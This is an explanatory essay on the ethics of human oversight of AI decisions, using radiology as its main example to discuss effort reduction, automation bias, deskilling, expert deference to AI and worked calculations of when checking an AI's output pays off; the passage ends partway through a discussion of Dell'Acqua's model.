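# The ethics of human oversight of AI decisions when experts put less effort into their own judgement

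## What human oversight of AI decisions is, and three ways it weakens

Human oversight of AI means having people monitor what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers, courts and benefit agencies use it where an error could hurt someone. They usually give the job to the expert who made the decision before the AI arrived, such as the doctor, the recruiter or the caseworker. This assumes that the expert still judges cases for herself, but a good AI gives her less reason to do so and less practice at it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They measure its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough to make oversight effective.

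This has gone furthest in radiology, the reading of medical images. Knowable Magazine reports that about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026 were for radiology. A radiologist covering an emergency department at night, for example, might receive one head CT scan after another. An AI tool analyses each scan for bleeding, highlights suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and drafts a report. The radiologist reads the draft, changes it if she sees fit, and signs it before it goes to the doctors treating the patient. The patient may die if she approves a report that misses a bleed, or undergo an unnecessary procedure if she approves a false alarm. According to Medical Brief, a licensed physician in the United States must approve the AI's findings, so liability rests with the radiologist and not with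 the company that sells the tool.

The radiologist is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare such a person to a gate. They contrast the gate with a switch, a person "on the loop" who can stop or change an output that would otherwise go ahead. If the hospital set its software to release every report after ten minutes unless the radiologist objected, she would become a switch. Her inattention would then let a report through instead of holding it back.

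Neither position guarantees that anyone checks the AI's output. The radiologist can sign every draft without opening the images and still serve as a gate. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the word "overseer" for someone whom the organisation has prepared for the task and who can consciously monitor the system and intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows them and does not count routine approval as oversight. Effective oversight is review by someone with the information, skill, time, authority and motivation to catch and correct errors. Nominal oversight exists on paper but would not change the outcome if the AI were wrong.

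Lawmakers and organisations have several reasons for wanting the radiologist there. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a count of more than forty US government policies that call for human involvement in algorithmic decisions, and they list nine roles that the human might fill. The most familiar role is to correct the tool's mistakes and fit its general output to the particular patient. The radiologist also provides accountability, since a patient or a court can demand an explanation from a doctor. Another reason is respect for the person affected, on the view that someone should consider a serious matter in his life and not leave it wholly to a machine, however accurate. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems mainly to protect against remaining risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

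*Humanwashing* (2026) criticizes developers for offering a "human in the loop" as reassurance without specifying what the human does. Crootof and colleagues describe a related mistake among policymakers, who see that algorithms do something badly and add a person to compensate. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The mistake is to treat the human and the machine as separate parts whose strengths add up. A radiologist's skill at reading scans alone doesn't show how well she reads them with an answer already on the screen.

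### Assistance and oversight

An AI tool can assist a radiologist, or she can oversee it. The two are easy to confuse because the equipment may be identical. When the tool assists her, she reads the scan, forms a view, looks at the regions the tool has highlighted, perhaps looks at the scan again, and then makes the decision herself. When she oversees the tool, it produces the reading and she checks it.

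Electronic records have warned doctors about dangerous drug interactions for decades. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that physicians override those warnings about half the time. In that arrangement, the doctor makes the decision with advice from the computer. With newer image-reading tools, Langlotz says, the radiologist instead evaluates each decision the AI makes. Nearly all of them are correct, and the radiologist has to find the rare one that is wrong, often without an explanation of how the tool reached it.

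An expert can go from making judgements to approving an AI's without anyone deciding on the change. While an AI tool is mediocre, a radiologist reads every scan in full and regards the tool's marks as a nuisance. As it improves, she opens its output first to save time. Later she reads closely only where it has marked something. The hospital sees that she gets through more scans and sends her more. Her signature, screen and job title are the same, but she now approves readings instead of making them. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, describe a general shift in experts' work from performing tasks to overseeing AI outputs.

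The framework of Gaube and colleagues has the same ambiguity. In their example, the radiologist who uses the tool belongs to the "task layer", the people and machines that do the work, while a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses belongs to the "oversight layer". Elsewhere they count a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report as real-time oversight. The night radiologist fits both descriptions. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but they warn that someone who is part of a process may lack the distance to check it. They suggest a second, independent overseer higher up.

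They also suggest asking whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means, although they devised this test for a slightly different distinction. Langlotz's hypothetical shows how much the answer can matter. An AI tool finds 95 percent of the lung nodules on chest scans and radiologists find 90 percent. Of 100 nodules, the tool misses five, and a radiologist who searches the whole scan herself will find some of them. If her misses had nothing to do with the tool's, she would find four or five, and the pair would find more than 99. (Faint nodules are probably hard for both, so the real gain would be smaller.) A radiologist who inspects only what the tool has marked finds none of the five, so the pair can find no more than 95.

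Earlier workers who ended up supervising machines were better placed to judge the output. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Hallsworth points out that weavers who watched power looms had given up the handwork but kept their eye for well-made cloth. AI takes over the judging itself, which is the skill a supervisor needs.

### Effort reduction, automation bias and deskilling

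Suppose the tool's draft report misses a small bleed and the radiologist signs it. The hospital's records show that she signed a wrong draft, but not why she failed to correct it. The reason determines what the hospital should do next.

She may have been able to see the bleed but not looked for it. She flicked through the images, left the earlier scans unopened and signed. This is effort reduction, in which an expert gathers less evidence or thinks less about a case because an AI output is available. She need not be lazy to do this. She has learned from months of correct drafts that looking rarely changes anything, and the queue is long. Hallsworth adds that people who feel they have lost control over an outcome also feel less responsible for it. Faas and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, list motivation as a separate condition of effective oversight, alongside knowledge and the power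 to intervene. The remedies for effort reduction change her reasons or her opportunity to look, such as fewer scans per hour, credit for the errors she catches, or a way of noticing when she has stopped checking.

A radiologist may look carefully at an image, notice a faint bright patch, and dismiss it because the AI tool did not mark it. This is automation bias, which means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following its errors or by missing what it fails to flag. Some radiologists use a separate term, "automation complacency", for trusting the tool when it flags nothing. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of a radiology technology company, told Knowable Magazine that in both cases radiologists let the AI change their level of suspicion "without realizing it".

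How much a radiologist should rely on an AI tool depends partly on how likely the condition was before the tool was used, as well as on the tool's accuracy. Suppose 20 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and a tool is right 95 percent of the time both on scans with a bleed and on scans without. It will flag 19 of the 20 bleeds and 49 of the 980 healthy scans. Only 28 percent of its 68 flags are correct, so a radiologist who treats a flag as settled gives it far too much weight. The 932 scans without a flag include only one missed bleed, so the absence of a flag is strong reassurance for the average patient. But if a patient's symptoms already made a bleed as likely as not, an unflagged scan still leaves a 1 in 20 chance of a bleed, so reliance that is reasonable across all the scans can be unreasonable for that patient.

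Deference means adopting the AI's output as one's own judgement, with or without good reason. A radiologist who accepts the tool's measurement of a lesion because it measures better than she does has good reason. Automation bias is deference without good reason. The remedies for it change the order and form in which she receives information. She can record her own reading before seeing the tool's output, and the tool can show its confidence instead of a bare yes or no. Training can also cover the tool's known weak spots. Kottler gives the example of a tool that errs on 30 percent of scans if the patient moved.

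A third possibility is that she looked carefully and gave the tool no undue weight, but missed the bleed because she has read too few scans on her own in recent years to recognise one of that kind. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A younger colleague who trained with the tool always switched on might miss the same bleed because he never acquired the skill. Regular practice without the tool helps the older radiologist, while the younger one benefits from teaching that includes the ordinary scans the tool would otherwise have read for him.

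A remedy for one of these failures may leave the others in place. More time per scan helps a radiologist who has been rushing, but not one who cannot recognise a bleed. A week of reading scans without the tool may restore that skill, but it doesn't help a skilled radiologist who is rushing. Recording a reading before seeing the tool's output protects a careful radiologist from undue influence, but a bored one can type "normal" without studying the scan and wait for the tool's answer.

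A department needs to know which of these failures it has, and the rate at which radiologists agree with the tool is a poor guide. Kottler proposes monitoring this rate. If a radiologist accepts the tool's result 99 times in 100 and the tool is only 95 percent accurate, somebody should talk to her. This is a sensible warning sign, but the same rate could come from a radiologist who does not look at the images, one who looks but defers to the tool, or one who can no longer tell when the tool is wrong. To distinguish between them, the hospital also needs to measure how well she does the task without the AI. If she finds the bleeds on test scans, her skill is intact, and the time she normally spends on images gives some indication of whether she is putting in too little effort or giving the tool too much weight. People try harder on tests, so a good score shows what she can do but not how well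 she works on an ordinary night shift.

The failures also make one another worse. A radiologist who looks less closely at scans gets less practice, and as her skill fades she has more reason to rely on the tool. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the general claim that oversight degrades the overseer. They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and ask a user for approval along the way. The claim is probably strongest for agents, because the user may never do the underlying work. A radiologist who still reads some of her scans without the tool has some protection against losing her skill.

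### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Most of this argument is older than AI in hospitals. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over routine control and human operators stood by for emergencies. By an irony she meant circumstances that produce the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but then leave that same operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of jobs, often with little support.

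The operator's skills meanwhile decay. An experienced operator who changes a setting by hand brings the process smoothly to its new level in a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time just watching may have become an inexperienced one. Yet operators take over only when something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. Their knowledge fades too, because people easily recall what they use often, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

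She was even more pessimistic about monitoring. Citing earlier studies of vigilance, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log did not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Engineers also asked the operator to check a computer that they had installed because it did the job better. She called this "an impossible task", asking on what basis the human should overrule the machine if human judgement was inadequate for the decision.

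Not all of Bainbridge's argument carries over to the radiologist. A plant operator sometimes has only seconds to take control of a moving process, whereas a scan stays still, and Bainbridge herself thought people were impressive problem solvers when free of time pressure. Checking is also possible for a radiologist who has information the tool lacks, such as the patient's history, or who makes different mistakes. Her points about attention and practice transfer more directly. A head scan without a bleed, shown beside a correct draft, is much like a display on which nothing happens. Researchers have begun to study whether medical skill decays as she feared, including in colonoscopy.

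Bainbridge's central claim was that automation can make the difficult parts of a task more difficult by taking away the easy parts. If the hospital lets the tool clear the plain scans and sends the radiologist only the doubtful ones, she must judge hard cases without seeing the ordinary ones that used to show her what normal looks like. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. She thought the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because they rarely need a human to intervene.

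## Is the question whether to trust AI over experts?

When an AI tool reads head scans more accurately than the radiologists who use it, the obvious question is whether they should simply follow it. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this mostly with examples from medicine. The argument for following the tool is short:

1. The AI makes fewer errors than the expert on this kind of case.
2. A person ought to follow the more reliable of two sources.
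3. So, where the two differ, the expert ought to defer to the AI.

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that once advanced AI surpasses doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with the AI's, which is an obligation that holds unless something outweighs it. They think it is arguably only a matter of time before AI reaches that point. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, point out that this leaves little room for a doctor's trained eye. Her know-how may excuse her for departing from the AI's verdict, but she has to justify doing so. Bjerring and Busch are themselves unhappy with this result because they expect a doctor who meets the obligation to violate central principles of patient-centred medicine.

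### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

The second premise sounds like common sense because people follow better-informed sources all the time. A patient with chest pain doesn't weigh his own theory of the pain against the cardiologist's. Philosophers call such a source an epistemic authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a definition on which a source is an authority for a person if it is substantially better placed than she is to find the truth in some domain, it can help her find it, and she correctly recognises this. So a scan-reading tool could be an authority for a first-year trainee but not for a specialist in brain imaging. Lange thinks some AI systems might qualify, though few current ones would do so easily. Narrow imaging tools that have passed rigorous clinical validation come close.

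According to the view Lange calls AI preemptionism, a person should let an AI authority's verdict replace her own reasons. She stops weighing the evidence and believes what the authority's output indicates. The argument for this is based on track records. Suppose an AI tool is wrong in 6 percent of cases and a radiologist in 10 percent. If she always adopts its verdict, she will be wrong in 6 percent. If she keeps her own view in some of the cases where they differ, and can't tell which ones to pick, her error rate will be somewhere between 6 and 10 percent, so using her own judgement can only make her less accurate than always deferring.

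On the rival view, a doctor should treat the AI's verdict as one more piece of evidence, perhaps a very weighty one, and add it to what she already has. Philosophers call this a total evidence view, and Lange defends a version of it. He objects that preemptionism is riskier with AI than with human authorities. A user may assume that such a successful system has already taken account of whatever she knows. A human adviser who lacks the relevant knowledge may hesitate or contradict himself, but an AI system often shows no such signs. And if a doctor sets aside her own reasons in favour of an opaque output, she receives no other reasons to replace them.

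The underlying disagreement between the two views is over whether she can tell when the authority is wrong. Lange's rule is meant to identify when she can. Under it, she should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider her deference when the case lies outside the domain for which the tool has been validated, such as a child's scan when the validation covered only adults, or when there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. She should do the same when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when she has information that the tool plausibly did not consider, for example that the patient takes blood thinners and fell that morning.

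For most scans, the radiologist should do the same thing under either view, because most scans meet none of these conditions. But she has to find out whether one of them applies, and she often cannot know that she has relevant information without opening the patient's record and looking at the images. Under Lange's rule, she therefore has to do much of the work that deference was supposed to save.

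### Testing the premises

For some narrow tasks the first premise is already plausible. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, reports a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses on 2,100 realistic written cases, in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85 percent of doctors. Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often overstate such results and that everyday clinical decisions are messier than the tests. They may be right about many tools, but this is a weak argument against deference because tools improve. It is more useful to assume the premise is true and ask what follows.

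The premise is about average accuracy, and a tool that is better on average can still be worse for some patients. A tool could be wrong in 4 percent of cases for nine-tenths of patients and in 24 percent for the remaining tenth, giving an overall error rate of 6 percent. If a radiologist is wrong in 10 percent of cases in both groups, she should follow the tool for most patients, but she is much more reliable than it is for the remaining tenth. Berz warns that overall gains can hide systematic harm to minority groups in this way. She also cites studies in which widely used hospital models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries, and attributes such failures to training data that did not prepare them for unusual patients.

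The radiologist's accuracy varies too. She may be wrong in 10 percent of cases overall but in only 3 percent of those where she feels certain. If the tool's error rate on those cases is still 6 percent, she is more reliable than the tool there, and the second premise favours her verdict. This depends on her confidence being a good guide to her accuracy, which a hospital can check but shouldn't assume.

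Berz concludes that doctors in England are negligent if they fail to act reasonably, which does not necessarily mean following the source with the best statistics. In her view, doctors have a duty to use or follow an AI tool only when an institution has endorsed it and they have enough information about it to make an informed judgement in context. Doctors are still not free to ignore good tools, and Berz notes that English courts have been willing to scrutinise a failure to use available diagnostic technology.

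#### Decisions that turn on values

Whether a scan shows a bleed is a question of fact, but many of the decisions that follow are not purely factual. Pozzi and colleagues build their argument around one such decision. In their example, a 75-year-old patient with a history of stomach or bowel bleeding and chronic kidney disease arrives at the emergency department short of breath. A scan shows a small clot in the lung. Untreated lung clots can be fatal, but small ones may not need treatment, and blood thinners, the drugs used to treat them, can cause serious bleeding. A hypothetical AI system recommends a full dose. The physician, Dr. Parker, would rather monitor the patient closely without blood thinners, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with them and is worried about taking them again.

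Dr. Parker and the system may agree completely about the scan, and both may favour caution, but the system's recommendation guards against the clot while hers guards against the bleeding. One can score a diagnosis for accuracy, but Pozzi and colleagues note that accuracy is a poor fit for treatment recommendations. There may be no correct answer against which to count errors, and the first premise depends on counting them.

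A defender of deference can answer that the decision should be divided, with the AI estimating the chances of a fatal clot and a serious bleed, and the doctor and patient deciding which risk they would rather run. This is a good answer where the division is possible, and it suggests that hospitals should prefer tools that report probabilities to tools that issue recommendations. But the AI would still reflect some value judgements because, as Susienka points out in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, developers have to decide which errors are acceptable. A bank might want a credit tool that avoids risky borrowers even if it turns away safe ones, so its designers would not be aiming only for accuracy. Someone also decides how many false alarms a bleed detector may raise for each bleed it catches, and a radiologist who defers to the detector accepts that decision along with the reading.

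#### Opacity

If two radiologists disagree, one can ask the other why. He might point to a bright patch, she might reply that the patient moved during the scan, and one of them may change their mind. A systematic review, *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, describes this exchange of reasoning as the way doctors detect one another's errors and blind spots, and reports the argument that an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning to them. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, conclude that a conflict between a doctor and an opaque AI isn't a disagreement between peers. The doctor must either adopt a diagnosis she cannot confirm or reject it without being able to explain adequately where it went wrong. Explanations generated after the fact may help, but Pozzi and colleagues point to signs that they can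 also give a false sense of justification.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, replies that human experts are opaque too. A patient cannot follow his neurologist's reasoning without similar training, yet he is right to rely on her. His trust rests on institutions, such as licensing and board certification, that verify her competence. If similar institutions could verify an AI system, relying on it could be reasonable despite its opacity, and refusing to use it could mean giving up large benefits.

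This reply is strong for patients but works less well for the radiologist. Ross takes from the philosopher John Hardwig three conditions under which a layperson may defer to an expert: he has not done the reasoning himself, he is not capable of doing it, and he cannot assess the expert's evidence. A radiologist who has read the scan meets none of these conditions, because she has done the reasoning, is trained to do it, and can assess at least the image, if not how the software analysed it. *The Deception of Certainty* links conflicts between doctors and AI to what philosophers call the "novice/two-expert problem", in which someone without expertise must choose between two experts who contradict each other. The radiologist's position is stranger, because she is one of the two experts and also a novice about how the tool works.

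Hardwig's conditions fit her much better if she has stopped reading scans, because she has then not done the reasoning. After enough years she may no longer be able to do it, or to tell whether the evidence supports the tool's output. Deferring to the tool would then become reasonable for her, though it was not when she began.

### When the expert and the AI disagree

Writers on human-AI disagreement have mostly looked for a rule that resolves it. (Pozzi and colleagues use "disagreement" for any case where an AI's output differs from the clinician's preferred course, without implying that the AI has opinions.) One option is for the expert always to defer to the AI. One reason Pozzi and colleagues discuss for doing so is that developers have probably trained and tested the tool on several experts' judgements, so following it is a little like following a panel. The expert could instead overrule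 the tool. Laws and guidelines often require that she be able to, but seldom specify when she should. Overruling a reliable system can be disastrous. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, where a person overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured.

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", in which an AI gives a second opinion on a doctor's diagnosis. The doctor goes ahead if the AI agrees with her, and asks another physician if its opinion differs too much from hers. Pozzi and colleagues object that consulting another physician takes time, which a patient with a clot may not have, and that this physician may propose a third course of action. They also worry that when the doctor and the AI agree, both may be wrong, and the agreement then makes the doctor more confident in a mistake. They call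 this problem "false confirmation".

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a different approach, a "peer model" that adds the clinician's probability for each possible diagnosis to the algorithm's and rescales the result. If the radiologist thinks a bleed is 80 percent likely and the tool's estimate is 30 percent, the combined figure is 55 percent. This is easy to do, but the combined figure hides how far apart the two estimates are, which is the most useful fact because somebody should find out why they differ.

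Pozzi and colleagues come closest to that thought. They argue that a disagreement can be valuable in itself, because it gives the doctor a reason to suspend her judgement, gather more evidence, repeat a test or adjust a dose. Dr. Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the system had first proposed. Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol for handling disagreements. Their argument is qualitative, but simple arithmetic shows how much a disagreement can be worth.

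#### A worked example

Suppose each case has two possible answers, such as bleed or no bleed. The AI is wrong in 6 percent of cases and the expert, working without it, in 10 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is no more likely to be wrong on a case the AI gets wrong than on any other. In 1,000 cases:

- both are right in 846 (0.94 × 0.90);
- only the expert is wrong in 94 (0.94 × 0.10);
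- only the AI is wrong in 54 (0.06 × 0.90);
- both are wrong in 6 (0.06 × 0.10).

The AI and the expert disagree in 94 + 54 = 148 cases, or 14.8 percent. Always following the AI leaves 60 errors, and always following the expert leaves 100. If somebody investigates every disagreement and always finds the right answer, only the 6 cases in which both were wrong remain, so comparing the AI's answers with those of the less accurate expert has helped to remove nine-tenths of the AI's errors.

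Nobody investigates perfectly. When the expert and the AI disagree, the AI is right in 94 of 148 cases, or about 64 percent, so an investigation has to be right more often than that to improve on deferring to the AI. If it finds the right answer in 80 percent of disagreements, about 36 errors remain. If it is no better than a coin toss, 80 remain, and the patients would have been better off if the expert had just followed the AI. The track-record argument is right that the expert's disagreement is a much better reason to investigate further than to overrule the AI.

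The AI's errors may also not be independent of the expert's. A faint bleed is hard for everyone to see, and a tool that learned from experts' labels may have learned to miss the same things they do. The comparison with a panel of experts is therefore a reason to expect shared mistakes as well as a reason to defer. With the AI's error rate held at 6 percent, the table shows what happens in 1,000 cases as its errors overlap more with the expert's.

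| Expert's errors | Disagreements | Errors if she always sides with the AI | Errors after perfect investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the AI's | 148 | 60 | 6 |
| Include half of the AI's errors | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Include all of the AI's errors | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Identical, because she copies the AI | 0 | 60 | 60 |

In each of the first three rows the expert makes 100 errors of her own, but the number of errors she can prevent falls from 54 to none. Her usefulness as a check depends as much on how far her errors overlap with the AI's as on her accuracy. There is some encouraging evidence that people and AI tend to make different errors. In the Max Planck study that Berz reports, this made groups combining the two more accurate than either alone. The study used written cases, however, and the overlap could be larger or smaller for a particular tool in a particular hospital.

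### An expert who changes when the AI arrives

The expert in the last row of the table now copies the AI and makes 60 errors instead of 100. Her department might well praise her for the improved accuracy, but it has lost the 148 disagreements between her and the AI that would have shown it which cases to check.

The argument for deference assumes that the expert's effort and skill are fixed. It compares the AI's error rate with hers, measured when she worked alone. But introducing the AI can reduce her effort and weaken her skill, and *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* warns that the skills at risk include those she needs to recognise the AI's errors.

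If she judges half the cases herself and copies the AI on the rest, 33 errors remain instead of 6, even if every disagreement is investigated perfectly. Her agreement with the AI also becomes weaker evidence that a verdict is right. When she judged every case independently, the two agreed on 852 cases and only 6 of those were wrong, or 0.7 percent. When she copies every verdict, they agree on all 1,000 and 6 percent are wrong. Kempt and Nagel's rule, which lets the doctor go ahead when the AI agrees with her, works well if she judges independently but catches no errors if she copies every verdict, and the paperwork would look the same either way.

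Losing skill causes a different problem. If her unaided error rate doubles to 20 percent but her errors stay independent, she and the AI are both wrong in only 12 cases, so in principle she is still a good check. But they now disagree in 236 cases, and whoever investigates those must reach the right answer about 80 percent of the time to do better than deferring to the AI. The expert often investigates them herself, with the same diminished skill.

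Either change makes the case for deference look stronger. As the expert gets worse, the gap between her and the AI widens, and the first premise becomes more obviously true, partly because people have already deferred to the AI.

Lange says his account mitigates the worry that experts will lose their skills, because they must stay active enough to notice when a reason not to defer applies. But this obligation doesn't give experts more time, practice or motivation to meet it.

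#### Whether the expert still adds anything

A defender of deference can reply that losing the expert's check matters only if it would catch errors. Suppose the AI improves until it is wrong in 0.5 percent of cases, while the expert, working alone, is still wrong in 10 percent. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 104 cases per 1,000, and the AI is right in all but four or five of those. Investigating these disagreements would have to produce the right answer about 96 percent of the time to do better than deferring to the AI. Keeping the expert in the decision may then harm more patients than it helps.

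The reply is correct, so experts' independent judgement can't be defended as valuable in every decision. Where an expert adds nothing, removing her from the decision may be better than having her sign off on it. But the AI's error rate alone doesn't show whether she adds anything. Throughout the table, the AI is wrong in 6 percent of cases, yet the number of errors the expert can help to prevent ranges from 54 to none. A hospital can find out how much she contributes only by comparing her unaided verdicts with the AI's, which it can't do once she has stopped forming them. An expert who usually contributes little may also contribute much more when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts seeing different patients. Lange makes a similar point about experts who can no longer respond when an AI encounters situations outside its training.

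### What the trust question settles

Experts should sometimes trust AI over their own judgement. Suppose a radiologist and an AI tool read a scan differently, and she has no time for another test. If the tool has a better record on similar patients and she has no relevant information that it lacks, she should go with the tool. Pride in her training is not a reason to overrule it. This applies to questions of fact, but a better record at reading scans doesn't settle a choice that depends on which risk the patient would rather take.

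Susienka would add that a human should make some decisions even when the AI's answer is correct. Someone facing life in prison, or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake for them. A merely accurate system would not provide that, and neither would a judge or doctor who signs its output without reading it.

Asking whether to trust the AI or the expert also assumes that the expert has formed her own judgement. A radiologist, for example, may be right to defer to the tool in each case and still, over several years, lose the ability to form a judgement worth comparing with the tool's. She can do something about this herself, but her department decides how many scans she must read in an hour, whether she sees the tool's answer before or after she looks at the scan, and how often she works without the tool.

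## Why a better AI gives experts less reason to check it

A radiologist with a draft report on her screen can sign it at once or check it against the images first. Checking takes time and concentration, and she usually finds nothing wrong. If we treat her choice as weighing that effort against the benefit of checking, simple arithmetic shows why a more accurate tool can lead a sensible person to check less. The same arithmetic helps to separate the cases where she wrongs somebody by checking less from those where she doesn't.

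### The decision to check

Five quantities matter:

- p, the AI's error rate;
- q, the chance that checking catches and corrects an error if there is one;
- f, the chance that checking leads the expert to overturn an output that was correct;
- L, the loss from a wrong final decision;
- c, the cost of checking, in time and effort.

Checking turns a wrong output into a right one in a share pq of all cases. It turns a right output into a wrong one in a share (1 − p)f. So checking pays when

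(pq − (1 − p)f)L > c.

Suppose q is 0.8 and f is 0.01, a check takes $20 worth of the radiologist's effort, and a wrong report does $10,000 of harm. She bears $500 of that harm, mostly through damage to her reputation, and the patient and the hospital bear the rest.

If the AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, the bracket comes to 0.016 − 0.0098 = 0.0062. A check is then worth $62 to everyone combined, well above its cost of $20, but only $3.10 to her. She therefore skips it if she considers only her own costs.

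If the AI is wrong in 0.1 percent of cases, the bracket is negative and each check does about $92 of harm, before counting her time. In 100,000 cases, she would correct 80 errors and introduce 999 new ones.

| AI error rate | Value of a check to everyone | Value to the expert | Worth $20 to everyone? | Worth $20 to her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $710 | $35.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | $305 | $15.25 | Yes | No |
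| 2% | $62 | $3.10 | Yes | No |
| 1% | −$19 | −$0.95 | No | No |
| 0.1% | −$92 | −$4.60 | No | No |

With these numbers, a self-interested radiologist stops checking the AI once its error rate falls below about 6.2 percent. For everyone's sake, she should keep checking until it falls below about 1.5 percent. As the AI improves, she can therefore go from checking it to not checking when she still should, before the error rate gets so low that checking is no longer worthwhile overall.

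### When less effort is wrong

At a 2 percent error rate, a radiologist who skips the check saves herself effort worth $20 but costs the patient and the hospital an expected $59. They have a complaint against her, or against whoever arranged her work so that she would skip the check. At 0.1 percent, nobody has that complaint, because a hospital that made her check the report would waste her time and make the patient less safe.

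The second verdict depends on the losses assumed. The formula counts a missed bleed and a false alarm as equally bad, though a missed bleed is usually worse. At 0.1 percent this makes little difference, because checking would still do slight harm even if wrongly overturning a report were only a tenth as bad as missing an error. The size of the loss from a missed error matters more. If she always asked a colleague before overturning a report, and so never overturned a correct one, a check would be worth $8 at a loss of $10,000, and skipping it would be reasonable. At a loss of $100,000 the check would be worth $80, and skipping it would be wrong.

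The relevant error rate is also the rate for the kind of case in front of the expert, which may be far higher than the tool's overall rate. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the economist Gérard Cachon describes knowing which tasks the AI handles reliably as a "third skill", in addition to reviewing and fixing its output.

An organisation also has to estimate the error rate from audited outputs because, as Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages*, nobody can determine it by inspecting the model. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1.5 percent, a hospital would need to audit about 200 drafts in a row without finding an error. A radiologist may therefore be right to stop checking, but only if the hospital has already done a thorough audit.

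Finally, q may fall below 0.8 as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so a more accurate AI may leave errors that are harder to catch. If q fell to 0.5 when the AI's error rate was 2 percent, the value of a check to everyone would fall from $62 to $2. Checking would then no longer be worth her time, though the hospital might do better to find out why she misses so many errors.

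### Checking for less time

The radiologist can also shorten her check instead of skipping it. Lijo models checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to turn up an error. In his example, a worker takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later. A worker who takes all this time into account checks for about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and for about 4 minutes if it is wrong in 2 percent. In both cases, 0.85 percent of her finished work contains an error. Until the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85 percent, a better AI makes her faster but doesn't change the accuracy of her finished work.

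This worker treats the later costs as her own. If she bore only a twentieth of them, as the radiologist does, she would stop checking once the AI's error rate fell below 25 percent. If the AI were wrong in 10 percent of cases, she would let all of those errors through.

A worker can also check too little because she overestimates the AI. If she thinks it errs in 1 percent of cases when it errs in 10, she saves about 12 minutes on each task, but everyone together loses about 34 minutes once the extra errors are included. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a similar danger for a worker who divides limited time among many projects. If she judges the AI's capability accurately, a better AI always increases their combined output, because she spends less time on each project and completes more of them. If she overestimates it, she may cut her effort so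 much that their combined output falls as the AI improves over some range of capability. If she underestimates it, their output still rises, but more slowly.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that a worker with accurate beliefs may still reasonably delegate more to an AI than her institution would want, if an error harms the institution more than it harms her. The AI adds to her options, so if she chooses rationally, she can't end up worse off by her own standards, and neither can an institution with the same standards. Two workers with almost the same ability to spot errors may also behave very differently, with one checking the AI's work and the other approving all of it.

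### Dell'Acqua's model

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua makes the stronger claim that a more precise AI can make the final decisions less accurate, even if the person using it knows exactly how good it is. In his model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough to hire. The AI scores the candidate, and the recruiter uses the score to form a posterior, her updated estimate of the chance that the candidate is good. She can then follow the score or spend effort C studying the application, which always reveals the right answer.

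Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her, and the effort of studying an application, C, subtracts 0.2. If the posterior is 90 percent, accepting the candidate without studying the application is right nine times in ten, so it is worth 0.9 on average. Studying the application would make her right every time, but subtracting C leaves 0.8, so she accepts without studying it. If the posterior is 60 percent, accepting without study is worth only 0.6, so she studies the application. She does so only when the posterior is between C and 1 − C, or between 20 and 80 percent in this example.

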